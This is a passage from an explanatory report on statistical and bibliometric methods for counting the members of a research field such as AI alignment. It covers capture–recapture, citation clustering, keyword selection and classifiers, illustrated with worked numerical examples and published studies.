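Statistical methods for estimating what a snowball misses depend on how the analyst chose the seeds. In 1961 Leo Goodman described a design in which every member of a population has the same known chance of becoming a seed, independently of everyone else. Each seed names a fixed number of people, those people name the same number of others, and so on for a fixed number of stages. Goodman used the answers to study relationships, for example by estimating how many pairs of people would name each other. The population's size can be estimated from the number of seeds alone. If everyone has a 5% chance of becoming a seed, the estimate is 20 times the number of seeds.

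In 1994, Ove Frank and Tom Snijders proposed estimators for cases where that chance is unknown but the same for everyone. Their method also assumes that each seed is equally likely to name any member of the population, as Félix-Medina, Monjardin and Aceves-Castro (2015) explain in *Combining link-tracing sampling and cluster sampling*.

The simplest version uses links between seeds. Suppose a population of *N* people includes *n*₀ random seeds. A random link from one seed leads to another seed with probability (*n*₀ − 1)/(*N* − 1). Let *r* be the number of links from seeds to other seeds, counting each such tie once from each end, and let *s* be the number of links from seeds to everyone else. Then *r*/(*r* + *s*) should be close to that probability, and solving for *N* gives

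*N* = *n*₀ + (*n*₀ − 1)*s*/*r*.

In the invented field of 600 members, each with eight coauthors in the field, 50 random seeds have 400 links. About 32 of these should lead to other seeds (*r*) and the other 368 to non-seeds (*s*), which gives an estimate of about 610 members.

If the analyst picks 50 well-known people who often work together, and 64 of their links lead to other seeds, the estimate drops to about 310. If the analyst instead avoids choosing people who work together, and only 16 links lead to other seeds, it rises to about 1,230. Hand-picked seeds can therefore halve or double the estimate for the same field.

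Frank and Snijders suggested drawing seeds from several sources and avoiding clusters of people within each source. Vincent and Thompson (2014), in *Estimating the Size and Distribution of Networked Populations with Snowball Sampling*, expect that even then the seeds will include too many well-connected people, which would make the estimate too low. According to Félix-Medina and colleagues, the method gave reasonable figures for heroin users in the Dutch city of Groningen but underestimated the number of homeless people in Budapest, possibly because the seeds there were not random.

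Even with random seeds, an estimator can be badly wrong. Vincent and Thompson simulated sampling from a real network of 5,492 people at risk of HIV in Colorado Springs. They drew random seeds 500 times and followed the links for one wave each time. The samples averaged 138 seeds and 871 people in the first wave.

| Method | Average estimate (true size 5,492) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Frank and Snijders, using links between seeds | 6,127 | 2,905 |
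| Frank and Snijders, using the number of different people reached | 3,193 | 586 |
| Vincent and Thompson's model | 3,006 | 457 |
| Overlap between two random lists | 5,538 | 1,136 |

The two methods with the smallest standard errors were the least accurate. None of the 500 intervals from Vincent and Thompson's model contained the true size. Both methods assume that links form independently, at least within broad groups of people. In a real network, many links lead to the same popular people, and under the formulas this repetition implies a small population. Vincent and Thompson consider their model best suited to networks where a person's contacts are seldom linked to each other. Coauthorship networks are usually the opposite, because every paper with three authors links all three.

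Félix-Medina and colleagues study a way to get random seeds without a list of members. The analyst lists places where members gather, draws some at random and uses everyone there as seeds. In a research field, the places could be laboratories, and the list could be incomplete. The method worked reasonably well in simulations, but only when the samples were large, covering more than about half.

Another approach estimates size from how quickly the degree bias shrinks. A search soon uses up the well-connected people in a small population and starts finding people with fewer links, but this takes longer in a large one. Handcock, Gile and Mar (2014), in *Estimating hidden population size using Respondent-Driven Sampling data*, combine data from such a search with the analyst's prior knowledge of the likely size. Their method gave sensible results for networks of known size from a study of American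 adolescents.

### Comparing two lists

Comparing two lists, the method with the best average in the table, does not need links. Biologists use *capture–recapture* to count animals they cannot all catch. They catch some, tag and release them, then catch a second batch and see how many have tags.

Suppose they tag *n*₁ animals, then catch *n*₂, of which *m* have tags. If every animal is equally likely to be in the second batch, the share with tags, *m*/*n*₂, should be close to the share of the whole population with tags, *n*₁/*N*. This gives

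*N* = *n*₁*n*₂/*m*,

which statisticians call the Lincoln–Petersen estimate. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) lists other things people have counted this way, including faults in computer code and papers on a topic. *About the size of Google Scholar* (2014) estimated how many documents that search engine held from its overlap with a rival. Loe and Jensen (2015), in *Citation Analysis with Mark-and-Recapture*, use the method to judge how complete a literature search is and when to stop. An analyst running a snowball could use the same rule.

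The estimate becomes unstable when few names match, and it has no value at all when none do. A version from the statistician Douglas Chapman reduces the problem by adding one to each count:

*N* = (*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1)/(*m* + 1) − 1.

Suppose an analyst has a list of 400 researchers from a snowball and another of 900 from conference programmes, and 150 people are on both. The first formula gives 400 × 900/150 = 2,400, and Chapman's gives 2,392. Together the lists have 1,150 different names, so more than half of the estimated field is on neither.

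This is the same calculation as list length × precision ÷ recall. The conference list includes 150 of the 400 people on the snowball list, so the analyst estimates its recall at 37.5%. If everyone on the conference list belongs to the field, its precision is 1, and the estimated size of the field is 900 × 1 ÷ 0.375 = 2,400 people.

Errors in the lists can change the result a lot:

| Situation | Calculation | Estimate |
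|---|---|---|
| No errors | 400 × 900/150 | 2,400 |
| Misspelt names hide 30 of the 150 matches | 400 × 900/120 | 3,000 |
| 300 names on the longer list do not belong, and none of them is among the matches | 400 × 600/150 | 1,600 |

In the last case, an analyst who doesn't remove the 300 names gets 2,400 instead of the correct 1,600. The estimate is too high by a factor of 1.5, which is one divided by the longer list's precision of two thirds. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), a study of links within a computer-checked mathematical text, shows that the same factor applies when one list is complete and correct and the other has wrong entries.

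Chance in who appears on each list also adds some uncertainty. With 150 matches, the standard error is about 140, which gives a 95% range of roughly 2,100 to 2,700. That range covers only this source of error, and the other two results fall outside it. An analyst who reports it without checking names and relevance will therefore seem far more certain than the data allow.

Both lists also need to cover the same period and target population. Comparing a list of alignment researchers with a list of AI safety researchers gives, at best, an estimate of the number of AI safety researchers.

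### When the lists are not independent

The formula assumes that people on one list are no more likely than anyone else to be on the other. This is often false for lists of researchers, because prominent people are easier to find by almost any method. Suppose a field of 2,400 has 600 prominent members and 1,800 less prominent ones, and everyone on either list belongs to the field.

| Group | Members | On the snowball list | On the conference list | On both |
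|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prominent | 600 | 240 | 450 | 180 |
| Less prominent | 1,800 | 160 | 450 | 40 |
| Total | 2,400 | 400 | 900 | 220 |

The estimate from the totals is 400 × 900/220, or about 1,640, which misses almost a third of the field. The estimate is too low because *positive dependence* creates extra matches.

Within each group, however, the lists are independent, so separate calculations give 240 × 450/180 = 600 and 160 × 450/40 = 1,800, which add up to the correct total. An analyst who can sort people by prominence, perhaps by number of papers, can remove much of the error.

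Another solution is to use a second list that includes well-connected and poorly connected members at the same rate, so that the snowball's degree bias doesn't distort the estimate. If the conference list had 37.5% of each group, it would include 225 prominent people and 675 others. The overlap would be 90 + 60 = 150, and the estimate would be correct at 2,400, although the snowball list would still favour prominent people.

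One way to get such a list is to draw authors at random from a broad collection of the field's papers. Drawing papers at random and taking their authors would work less well, because people with many papers would come up more often. Either way, the estimate would exclude people who do not publish.

Analysts can also create positive dependence by accident if they take the snowball's seeds from the conference list, because those seeds are then certain to be in both samples.

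*Negative dependence* occurs when being on one list makes a person less likely to be on the other. This reduces the number of matches and makes the estimate too high. It might affect a list of journal authors and a list of company staff if people in companies publish less. With only 90 matches, lists of 400 and 900 people give an estimate of 4,000. With no matches, Chapman's formula gives 361,300, which mostly reflects that the lists cover different groups of people.

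### What a third list adds

Two lists give only three counts: the number of people on only the first, on only the second, and on both. These are enough to estimate the field's size and each list's recall, but not to check whether the lists are independent. A third list makes that check possible.

In the field of 2,400, suppose the analyst adds a list of 240 people that includes a tenth of every group.

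| Pair of lists | People on both | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Snowball and conference | 220 | 1,640 |
| Snowball and third list | 40 | 2,400 |
| Conference and third list | 90 | 2,400 |

The disagreement shows that at least one pair of lists is not independent, and the third list helps identify which. Of its 240 people, 40 are on the snowball list and 90 are on the conference list. If those two lists were independent, about 40 × 90/240 = 15 people would be on all three. In fact 22 are, so the snowball and conference lists share more people than chance would explain.

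Three lists give seven counts, one for each combination of lists a person can appear on, while two lists give only three. Statistical models can use the extra counts to estimate the dependence between each pair of lists, but they still need an assumption about the people on none of the lists. If all three lists over-represent prominent people to a similar degree, the estimates from the three pairs can be close to each other and all much too low.

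A third list also reduces random error. Vincent and Thompson (2012), in *Estimating Population Size with Link-Tracing Sampling*, ran simulations on a network of 595 drug users and other people at risk of HIV. Two random lists of 60 people gave an average estimate of 592 with a standard error of 245. Three lists gave 593 with a standard error of 126, although part of the improvement came from having more names.

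Vincent and Thompson then added up to ten people to each list by following links. Including these people directly would bias the estimate. A search could have collected the same people in different orders, each implying a different set of random starting members, so the method averages the estimates from all these orders, giving more weight to the more likely ones. This cut the standard error to 221 with two lists and 114 with three. The method still needs random starting samples, which Vincent and Thompson acknowledge are unlikely in practice.

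They also tried models that allow for some people being easier to find than others. Two of these had standard errors of about 1,100 and 3,100 for a population of 595, so they were useless with lists this short. A simpler formula that estimates only a lower bound had a standard error of 136. If every available list over-represents prominent people in a field, a lower bound may be the most an analyst can defend.

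## Finding the field's boundary by clustering citations

A search through coauthors misses people who write alone or only with a few colleagues. Another method starts with papers. An algorithm sorts a large collection of papers into *citation clusters*, groups of papers with many citation links between them. The analyst decides which clusters belong to the field and lists everyone who wrote a paper in them. Someone who always writes alone will be on the list if one of their papers is in a chosen cluster. Each paper goes into only one cluster, but a person can belong to several fields if their papers are in different clusters.

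### Three ways to link papers

In the earlier example of five invented papers by Ito, Jansen and others, paper 2 cites paper 1, paper 3 cites papers 1 and 2, paper 4 cites paper 2, and paper 5 cites papers 3 and 4. An analyst can turn these citations into links in three ways.

| Type of link | Two papers have a link if | Pairs with a link |
|---|---|---|
| Direct citation | one cites the other | 1–2, 1–3, 2–3, 2–4, 3–5, 4–5 |
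| Co-citation | a later paper cites both | 1–2, 3–4 |
| Bibliographic coupling | both cite the same earlier paper | 2–3, 3–4 |

Only direct citation connects all five papers. Co-citation leaves out paper 5 because nobody has cited it yet, and for the same reason it tends to miss a field's newest papers and the people who have just joined. Bibliographic coupling can include a paper as soon as it appears, but only if it shares a reference with another paper, and paper 5 does not.

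In large collections, direct citation also produces the fewest links. A paper with 40 references adds 40 direct links, but 780 co-citation links, one for each pair of works on its reference list. This is one reason Sjögårde and Ahlgren (2019) used direct citation in *Granularity of algorithmically constructed publication-level classifications of research publications*. Evidence on accuracy is mixed. *Center-Periphery Structure in Communities* (Wedell, Park and colleagues, 2021) cites two comparisons by the same pair of researchers. In the first, from 2010, bibliographic coupling combined with similarity of wording did best. The second, from 2017, was larger and favoured direct citation.

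### A clustering run

Waltman and van Eck (2013), in *A systematic empirical comparison of different approaches for normalizing citation impact indicators*, describe a clustering run on 8.2 million papers from 2003 to 2011. They found 80.6 million direct citations between these papers and treated citing and being cited the same. They began with the 7.9 million papers that were all connected to each other, directly or indirectly, by citations.

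The next step is to normalise the links. Biologists cite far more papers than mathematicians do, so without a correction the algorithm would treat biology as more tightly connected. A common solution is to give each paper a total weight of 1 and divide it equally among its links, so each link from a paper with 50 links has a weight of 1/50.

The analyst then needs a *quality function*, a formula that gives every possible grouping of the papers a score. One that analysts often use is the Constant Potts Model:

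*Q* = Σ [*e*<sub>c</sub> − *γ* *n*<sub>c</sub>(*n*<sub>c</sub> − 1)/2].

The sum runs over all clusters. Cluster *c* contains *n*<sub>c</sub> papers, and *e*<sub>c</sub> is the number of links inside it, or their total weight after normalising. The cluster has *n*<sub>c</sub>(*n*<sub>c</sub> − 1)/2 pairs of papers. Each link inside a cluster adds to the score, and each pair of papers, linked or not, subtracts *γ* (gamma), which is called the *resolution*. Held and Velden (2019), in *How to interpret algorithmically constructed topical structures of research specialties?*, chose the Constant Potts Model because modularity, an older quality function, can fail to separate small clusters in a very large network.

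Even ten papers can be grouped in 115,975 ways, so no computer can score every grouping of a large network. The Leiden algorithm, published in 2019, searches for a good grouping in rounds. It starts with each paper in its own cluster and moves papers one at a time to neighbouring clusters when this raises the score. It then looks inside each cluster for better-connected parts, treats each part as a single point, and repeats the process until no move helps. Unlike the Louvain algorithm it replaced, it guarantees that a chain of links joins all the papers in a cluster. The result depends partly on chance, so analysts run it many times. Held and Velden used 100 iterations with ten random starts each.

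Finally, the analyst sets a minimum cluster size and decides what to do with papers in smaller clusters. Merging a small cluster into a larger one may put a young field's authors in a neighbouring field. Held and Velden instead discarded small clusters, which removed less than 10% of their papers. Waltman and van Eck used bibliographic coupling to assign most of the papers outside the main network, but could not place about 82,000 papers, or 1% of the total.

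### How the resolution changes the count

Suppose a collection has 20 papers on supervising AI models, 20 on how models work internally, and 60 on making models robust to hostile inputs. Within each topic, 30% of the pairs of papers have a citation link. The share is 5% between supervision and internal workings, and 1% between either of these and robustness. The links are spread evenly, and each has a weight of 1.

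Of the 20 × 20 = 400 possible pairs between supervision and internal workings, 20 are linked. Merging the two topics adds 20 to the score and subtracts 400*γ*, so it raises the score only if *γ* is below 0.05. In general, merging two groups raises the score only if the share of linked pairs between them is greater than *γ*. Robustness joins the other two topics when *γ* is below 0.01.

The supervision papers have 70 authors and so do the papers on internal workings, with 15 people on both lists. The robustness papers have 210 authors, 10 of whom also wrote on at least one of the other topics. An analyst who starts from a supervision paper and counts the authors in its cluster gets one of three answers:

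| Resolution *γ* | Topics in the cluster | Papers | Authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | All three | 100 | 325 |
| 0.02 | Supervision and internal workings | 40 | 125 |
| 0.1 | Supervision | 20 | 70 |

The papers and links are the same each time. An analyst might reasonably report 125 alignment authors and 325 AI safety authors, but only after reading enough papers to know what the clusters contain. Above 0.3, even the single topics break into fragments.

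Real collections show the same effect. Waltman and van Eck divided the papers in their collection into 21, 161 or 1,334 research areas by changing the resolution and minimum size. They acknowledge that they chose these three levels somewhat arbitrarily.

Sjögårde and Ahlgren tried to find the right resolution by comparing clusters with journals. They assumed that a medium-sized journal whose articles often cite each other covers roughly one specialty, and chose about 1,100 such journals. They then clustered 30.7 million articles at six resolutions and measured how well the clusters at each resolution matched the journals, on a scale where 0 is the match expected by chance and 1 is a perfect match.

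| Resolution, in millionths | Match with journals | Clusters with at least 500 articles | Size of the cluster containing the median article |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.155 | 881 | 57,984 |
| 1.0 | 0.198 | 1,888 | 27,377 |
| 1.5 | 0.204 | 2,953 | 17,960 |
| 2.0 | 0.205 | 3,969 | 13,145 |
| 2.5 | 0.197 | 4,897 | 10,499 |
| 3.0 | 0.191 | 5,770 | 8,589 |

These resolutions are tiny because very few of the possible pairs among 30 million articles are linked. A value that suits one network is therefore of little use in another.

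Sjögårde and Ahlgren chose a resolution of 2.0, where the clusters best matched journals. But the match hardly changes between 1.0 and 2.5, while the typical cluster shrinks from about 27,000 articles to 10,000. Comparing clusters with journals therefore leaves the size of a specialty uncertain by a factor of more than two. Even at 2.0, the middle 80% of the distribution of specialty sizes ran from 187 to 2,040 articles in 2015, so the typical size is a poor estimate for any particular field.

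A high resolution can also leave most papers outside any cluster. Wedell and colleagues ran the Leiden algorithm on 14.7 million papers connected to research on exosomes, tiny packages that cells release. At a resolution of 0.05, 57% of the papers were in clusters of two or more, and the largest cluster had 960 papers. At 0.95, 8% were in such clusters, and the largest had 16. A count of researchers based on these clusters would miss anyone whose papers were all outside them.

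### Do clusters match what experts call a field?

Haunschild, Schier and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmically generated subject categories based on citation relations*, tested one cluster of 1,739 papers. Its labels included "overall water splitting", a way of making hydrogen from water. Two of the study's authors, both chemists, independently judged a random sample of 123 papers. They agreed that 57 were on topic and 48 were not, and disagreed about the other 18. The cluster's precision is therefore 46% if both chemists have to judge a paper on topic, or 61% if one is enough.

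To see what the cluster missed, Haunschild and colleagues searched a database for phrases about splitting water and producing hydrogen. Of the 1,692 papers they found and could match to clusters, only 695 (41%) were in the water-splitting cluster. The rest were spread across 247 clusters. The search seems to have been accurate, since it found 53 of the 57 papers that both chemists had accepted and none of the 48 they had rejected.

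The cluster and the search produced lists of nearly the same length, 1,739 and 1,692, although they had only 695 papers in common.

Part of the problem may be the label "water splitting". The cluster had four other labels, including a chemical compound and a method for making solids, so it may contain a real body of work that "water splitting" describes poorly. The test also covers only one topic, and Haunschild and colleagues say they do not know whether the result applies to other topics.

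Held and Velden found a similar problem in invasion biology, the study of species that spread into new habitats. They collected papers using search terms that researchers in the field had chosen, and looked up 25,627 of them in a classification that divides over 20 million papers into 4,047 clusters. One cluster on invasive plants and three on aquatic invasions together contained about a third of the field's papers. The rest were scattered across hundreds of clusters, and made up less than 10% of each.

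Many of the smaller clusters were about one kind of organism, such as crabs, oysters or jellyfish. Bascur, Verberne and colleagues report in *Which topics are best represented by science maps?* (2024) that Held and Velden's later study (2022) also found clusters about organisms instead of one for invasion biology. A likely reason is that someone studying an invasive crab cites other work on crabs, whether or not it concerns invasions. An analyst who kept only the four main clusters would miss most of the field, but keeping the rest would add more than nine unrelated papers for every relevant one.

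Bascur and colleagues studied which kinds of topics are well represented by clusters of papers. They took 2.9 million biomedical papers that the US National Library of Medicine had labeled with subject terms and clustered them at three resolutions. For each of about 10,000 terms, they picked the smallest number of clusters that together contained at least 25%, 50% or 75% of the papers with that term. They then measured the share of all papers in those clusters that had the term, which is the precision an analyst would get at a chosen level of recall.

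Bascur and colleagues compared 14 categories of terms under 45 combinations of settings. Diseases almost always ranked first and places almost always last. Organisms and parts of the body also did well. The category that includes the names of scientific fields was among the worst four, whether the clusters came from citations or from similar wording. The researchers conclude that how scientists cite each other is only weakly related to how they define their fields.

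The study did not cover AI. A paper belongs to AI alignment because of its purpose, but its citations may mostly concern the kind of model or training method it uses. If so, alignment would be more like invasion biology than research on a disease, and citation clusters would represent it poorly.

### What clusters are good for

Bascur and colleagues also defend clustering. A paper on lung cancer is about both lungs and cancer, but most algorithms put it in only one cluster, so the clusters cannot perfectly match every expert's field. Bascur and colleagues cite the network researchers Mark Newman and Aaron Clauset, who argue that clusters can describe meaningful structure even when they do not match the categories people expected. Clusters are also useful for prediction, as when companies look for telephone fraud among customers whose connections resemble those of known fraudsters. Experts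 usually agree with most of what they see in maps of their own field, although Bascur and colleagues warn that looking at a map may change an expert's view of the field.

This is a good argument for using clusters to explore research or find papers that a keyword search would miss, but a weaker one for using them to count the members of a named field. If the goal is to count people who work on alignment, a cluster in which half the papers are about something else gives the wrong number, even if it accurately shows who cites whom.

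### From papers to people

Chandrasekharan and colleagues looked for modern invisible colleges in immunology by clustering 2.16 million papers, and selected 100 clusters for review. Two of the researchers, who organise peer review in biomedicine, each read the titles and abstracts in 50 clusters. Together they judged 77 of the 100 to have a single clear theme. Of these, 35 also closely matched a cluster from a second algorithm.

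Each of the 35 clusters had 40 to 325 papers and 199 to 1,628 authors. In each cluster, 70% to 91% of the authors had written only one of its papers. Counting only people with at least two papers would bring many of these clusters closer to the size of Price's typical college, about 100 people.

A shared theme does not show that the authors form a community. One cluster outside the 35 had 108 papers, and all they had in common was that 107 of them cited the other one. Chandrasekharan and colleagues recommend removing such clusters. But they matched the 35 clusters using versions built from a single year's immunology articles and the papers linked to them, and 33 of those versions had exactly one fewer link than papers. That is the minimum needed to connect a cluster, so apart from papers at a cluster's hub, almost none cited more than one or two others in their cluster.

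Summing author counts across clusters counts some people many times. The 2.8 million authors in the immunology collection had papers in an average of 3.1 clusters each, so the sum would be almost nine million. One author had papers in 623 clusters. To count people in a field that covers several clusters, an analyst has to combine the author lists and remove the repeats.

Wedell and colleagues looked for clusters with a centre and a periphery, the pattern that Price and Beaver saw in the 1960s memo exchange. They required each paper in the centre to have citation links to at least five others there, and each paper on the periphery to have links to at least two in the centre. To find relevant clusters, they used 1,218 articles from the reference lists of 12 recent reviews as markers. They then examined two clusters in detail:

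| Main subject of the cluster | Papers | Authors | Authors with only one paper | Authors with at least two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exosomes and similar particles in cancer | 73 | 356 | 301 | 55 |
| The same particles in the nervous system | 145 | 742 | 650 | 92 |

Fourteen people wrote papers in both clusters, so the two have 1,084 distinct authors. Requiring each author to have at least two papers in a cluster would remove about 85% of authors in the first and 88% in the second. Some of those removed may be specialists whose other papers ended up in different clusters.

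The choice of clustering matters even more. Wedell and colleagues clustered the papers in 12 ways and looked for marker articles that were always together. They used eight such articles to find the 73-paper cluster, but another of the 12 clusterings put the same eight in a cluster of 3,630 papers. The four articles they used to find the 145-paper cluster were also together in a cluster of 213,670. They chose the smallest cluster each time, which was sensible for finding close-knit groups, but an analyst estimating the size of the whole field would have no obvious reason to do the same.

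### Eight clusters of AI safety research

Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which runs ETO, have used citation clusters to study AI safety. Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, looked for research on three topics. *Robustness* means working reliably under attack or in unfamiliar conditions. *Interpretability* is the study of how models work internally. *Reward learning* means having a system infer what people want instead of giving it a fixed goal. They worked in four steps:

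1. They chose keywords such as "adversarial example", "interpretability" and "AI alignment".
2. They kept clusters in which at least 5% of papers contained a keyword and at least 50% were about AI. This gave 42 clusters.
3. They read 20 to 30 titles from each and kept the 13 clusters that seemed to focus on safety.
4. They read the titles and abstracts of a random sample from each of the 13, and discarded clusters in which less than 40% of the papers seemed relevant.

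Eight clusters remained, with 15,197 papers.

| Topic | Clusters | Papers | Estimated share relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 3 | 6,154 | 79% to 96% |
| Interpretability | 2 | 5,004 | 79% to 86% |
| Reward learning | 3 | 4,039 | 56% to 81% |

Multiplying each cluster's size by the estimated share of its papers that are relevant gives between 12,400 and 12,700 relevant papers. This is a range because the brief has two sets of figures for two of the reward-learning clusters. The estimated shares are also uncertain by about ten percentage points.

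The 40% threshold worked well for the clusters it was applied to. The five clusters discarded in the last step had 2,775 papers, of which only about 530 were relevant by the same calculation. But Toner and Acharya thought the clusters they had rejected earlier probably contained plenty of relevant papers, and they did not estimate how many. For example, reward-learning research that uses deep reinforcement learning, a common way of training AI systems by trial and error, might be in a cluster about that method in general.

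They also left out a cluster of 1,268 papers on AI risks and the future of AI because it was not mainly technical. Its most cited works include *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which is in the Columbia students' canon, and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Toner and Acharya judged 41% of these papers relevant to AI safety and described the whole cluster separately.

The 15,197 papers are a poor guide to the size of the alignment field. By far the largest cluster, with 4,406 papers, is almost entirely about adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. The reward learning clusters are closer to alignment, but Toner and Acharya found that much of the work in them had other aims, such as making robots respond better to individual users. They also counted papers rather than authors.

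### A 25% threshold for trustworthy AI

Toney and Probasco (2023), in *Who Cares About Trust?*, used a simpler rule for *trustworthy AI*, a wider subject that includes privacy and fairness as well as safety. They found 322,209 AI papers from 2010 to 2021 whose titles or abstracts used at least one of 13 keywords, such as "safety", "bias" or "reliability". They then kept the 18 clusters in which at least 25% of the papers were in this set. According to ETO's *Exploring trustworthy AI research with the Map of Science, part 3*, these clusters had almost 30,000 recent articles.

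The rule adds papers that contain none of the keywords, which can make up as much as three quarters of a cluster. Some of these are relevant papers that a keyword search would miss, such as research on attacks that secretly corrupt a model's training data. The rule also removes many papers that match "safety" but aren't about making AI trustworthy, such as those on using AI to check whether cyclists wear helmets.

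The 25% rule also drops relevant papers in clusters where they are a small minority. "Safety" appeared in AI papers in 9,120 clusters and "reliability" in 15,103, so most clusters that contain these words did not qualify. Suppose a cluster of 400 papers includes 120 on alignment, and a cluster of 2,000 papers on language models includes 200. If all the alignment papers use a keyword and no others do, the rule keeps the first cluster and drops the second. The resulting list includes 280 papers on other subjects and omits 200 of the 320 on alignment.

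Toney and Probasco checked the titles of each cluster's core papers and found them all relevant. But core papers are the most central in a cluster, so they are probably more relevant than the rest. Toner and Acharya's random samples are a better test of precision. Toney and Probasco describe their clusters as a starting point for exploring the subject, not as the whole of it.

A fixed threshold can also make a field appear to grow suddenly. From around 2017, the share of keyword papers in a cluster on federated learning, which trains a model without collecting everyone's data in one place, rose from 24% to 45%. If the 25% rule were applied each year, it would exclude the whole cluster at first and then include all of it after the share rose by just one percentage point.

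### The Map of Science today

Both studies used the Map of Science, a public tool now run by ETO. CSET rebuilt the map's clusters in August 2021, so Toner and Acharya's eight no longer exist in their original form. Their brief lists the most similar new cluster for each. In 2023 the map showed more than 120,000 clusters. A cluster needed at least 50 papers, including five from the previous five years, to appear, so a new line of research could be too small to be included. Users can see each cluster's main concepts, its share of AI papers, and the countries and institutions that publish most in it.

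ETO has since updated the underlying data again. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* uses the map to identify notable clusters. It also uses the Research Almanac, a separate tool that selects papers with a classifier.

New papers bring new citations, which can move older papers to different clusters. A field's author count may therefore rise or fall between two versions of the map just because the clustering changed. To measure growth, an analyst should group the papers from one version by year and count the authors active each year.

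## Selecting papers from a seed list, by keywords or with a classifier

Clustering divides a whole collection of papers into groups that may not match the field an analyst wants to count. The alternative is to decide paper by paper which ones belong, then count their authors. Analysts usually do this by following citations from a list of known papers, searching for keywords, or using a *classifier*, a program that sorts papers into relevant and irrelevant. Many projects combine two of these methods.

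### Following citations from known papers

Chen (2018), in *Cascading Citation Expansion*, describes two ways to expand a list of seed papers. *Forward expansion* adds the papers that cite the seeds, and *backward expansion* adds the papers that the seeds cite. An analyst can repeat either step in waves, as with coauthors. The list grows fast. One 1990 paper on latent semantic indexing, a method for finding related texts, had 4,744 citing papers by 2018. Chen expects expansion to raise recall considerably while keeping precision reasonably stable.

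A database of AI safety papers from April 2026 gives some reason to doubt the second part. Its builder, a newcomer to the field, compiled about 350 seed papers by asking Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to find as many AI safety papers as it could and adding papers from existing lists. About 8,000 papers cited at least three of the seeds. From these, Claude picked out and read the roughly 3,000 that it confidently judged to be about AI safety. The database now has close to 4,000 papers, nearly all published since 2020.

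More than 60% of the papers that cited three seeds therefore failed Claude's test. Without the test, most of the list would have been papers that Claude judged to be on other subjects. Keeping only the confident cases probably also removed some borderline papers that belonged.

The three-citation rule exaggerates differences in how often papers cite the seeds. Suppose every paper has 30 references, and references to seeds are spread at random across the papers on a topic. If the seeds cover a topic well and receive 10% of its references, 59% of its papers cite at least three seeds. If the seeds cover a topic poorly and receive 2% of its references, about 2% of its papers do. Papers on the first topic cite seeds five times as often, but they are 27 times as likely to be on the list.

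Forward expansion also misses papers older than the seeds, which could not have cited them. The database's builder expects gaps in 2020 and 2021 because the starting list favoured recent work. Very new papers can be missing too, because a new line of research soon has its own papers to cite and may cite fewer than three seeds, and because citation databases take time to record new papers' references. Blog posts and other work outside the main preprint server are also under-represented. Backward expansion can reach older papers, but not those that nobody has cited.

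Asking a second AI model for more seeds may not add much variety. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026) tested models on 120 papers about one machine learning technique, with the authors' names replaced and the citation counts hidden. It reports that different models tend to cite the same papers, which it calls a "citation monoculture". If the models also suggest the same seeds, two models' lists will overlap more than independent lists would, and a capture–recapture estimate based on them will be too low.

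A seed list also goes out of date. Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding AI alignment research*, started with a bibliography from 2020 and added papers from two other bibliographies, a newsletter and their own searches. After removing papers that were not about alignment, they had 707 from the preprint server arXiv. The number of papers per year on this list dropped sharply after 2019, while posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, kept increasing. The team suspected that they had missed recent papers. Counting authors from the list would have made a growing field appear to shrink.

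### Searching for keywords

A keyword search can find a paper as soon as it appears, whatever it cites. But it is hard to choose words that people in the field use and others don't. Silva and Oduro (2026) point out in *Whose Safety?* that "alignment" can also mean matching up two images, and that "bias" has a statistical meaning as well as a social one. Roytburg and Miller used 114 safety keywords, including "testing" and "validation". In a test, these caught 91% of known safety papers, but they also matched so many irrelevant papers that Roytburg and Miller added a language model as a second filter. Experts can help choose keywords, but they may favour terms from their own specialty.

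Muñoz-Écija and colleagues compared three ways of marking out nanoscience:

- **Database category:** They took the journals that Web of Science, a commercial database, puts in its nanoscience category.
- **Keywords and clusters:** They searched for nanoscience keywords, found about a million papers, and chose 35 citation clusters where these were concentrated. They then kept journals that published enough of the papers in those clusters.
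- **Keywords and cited journals:** They used the same keywords, but kept the journals that the matching papers cited most, and added journals with "nano" in their titles.

They judged each journal by its own description of its scope. They also asked experts to judge a random sample of 50 papers, and 98 experts completed the questionnaire.

| Method | Journals | Precision for journals | Precision for papers | Recall for papers |
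|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database category | 88 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| Keywords and clusters | 76 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| Keywords and cited journals | 113 | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.46 |

The three methods found 163 different journals, but only 44 (27%) were on all three lists, and 93 were on just one. The second and third methods used the same keywords but agreed on only 48 of the 141 journals that either found, so an analyst's choices after a keyword search can matter as much as the keywords.

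All three methods look accurate when judged by journal, but much less accurate when judged paper by paper. Journals devoted to nanoscience also publish papers that experts do not consider nanoscience. The recall figures are probably too high, because they leave out relevant papers that none of the methods found.

The experts also disagreed with each other about every paper in the sample. Their agreement scored 0.27 overall and 0.09 among biologists, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. With so little agreement, a precision of 0.62 instead of 0.56 is weak evidence that one method is better.

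### Training a classifier

A classifier can weigh many features of a paper, so the result doesn't depend on any single word. Kirchner and colleagues trained one to find the recent papers their list had missed. They used a language model to convert each title and abstract into 768 numbers that represent its content. As contrast papers, they collected 1,679 papers that the 707 alignment papers cited but that were not on the list. They fitted a statistical formula to 80% of the papers so that it gives alignment papers high scores and contrast papers low ones, and kept the other 20% for testing.

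The classifier had an *AUC* of 0.75 on the test papers, which means it gives a randomly chosen alignment paper a higher score than a randomly chosen contrast paper 75% of the time. Guessing would achieve 50%. AUC stands for "area under the curve", where the curve plots the share of relevant papers accepted against the share of irrelevant papers accepted at every possible cutoff.

That result is less impressive than it may sound. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of the same width, a cutoff that accepts 5% of contrast papers would accept only about a quarter of alignment papers. The test was hard, though, because papers that alignment researchers cite are often on similar subjects. Some may be alignment papers missing from the original list, which the test would wrongly count as contrast papers. The classifier also reliably rejected 1,000 quantum physics papers, which almost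 any classifier could do.

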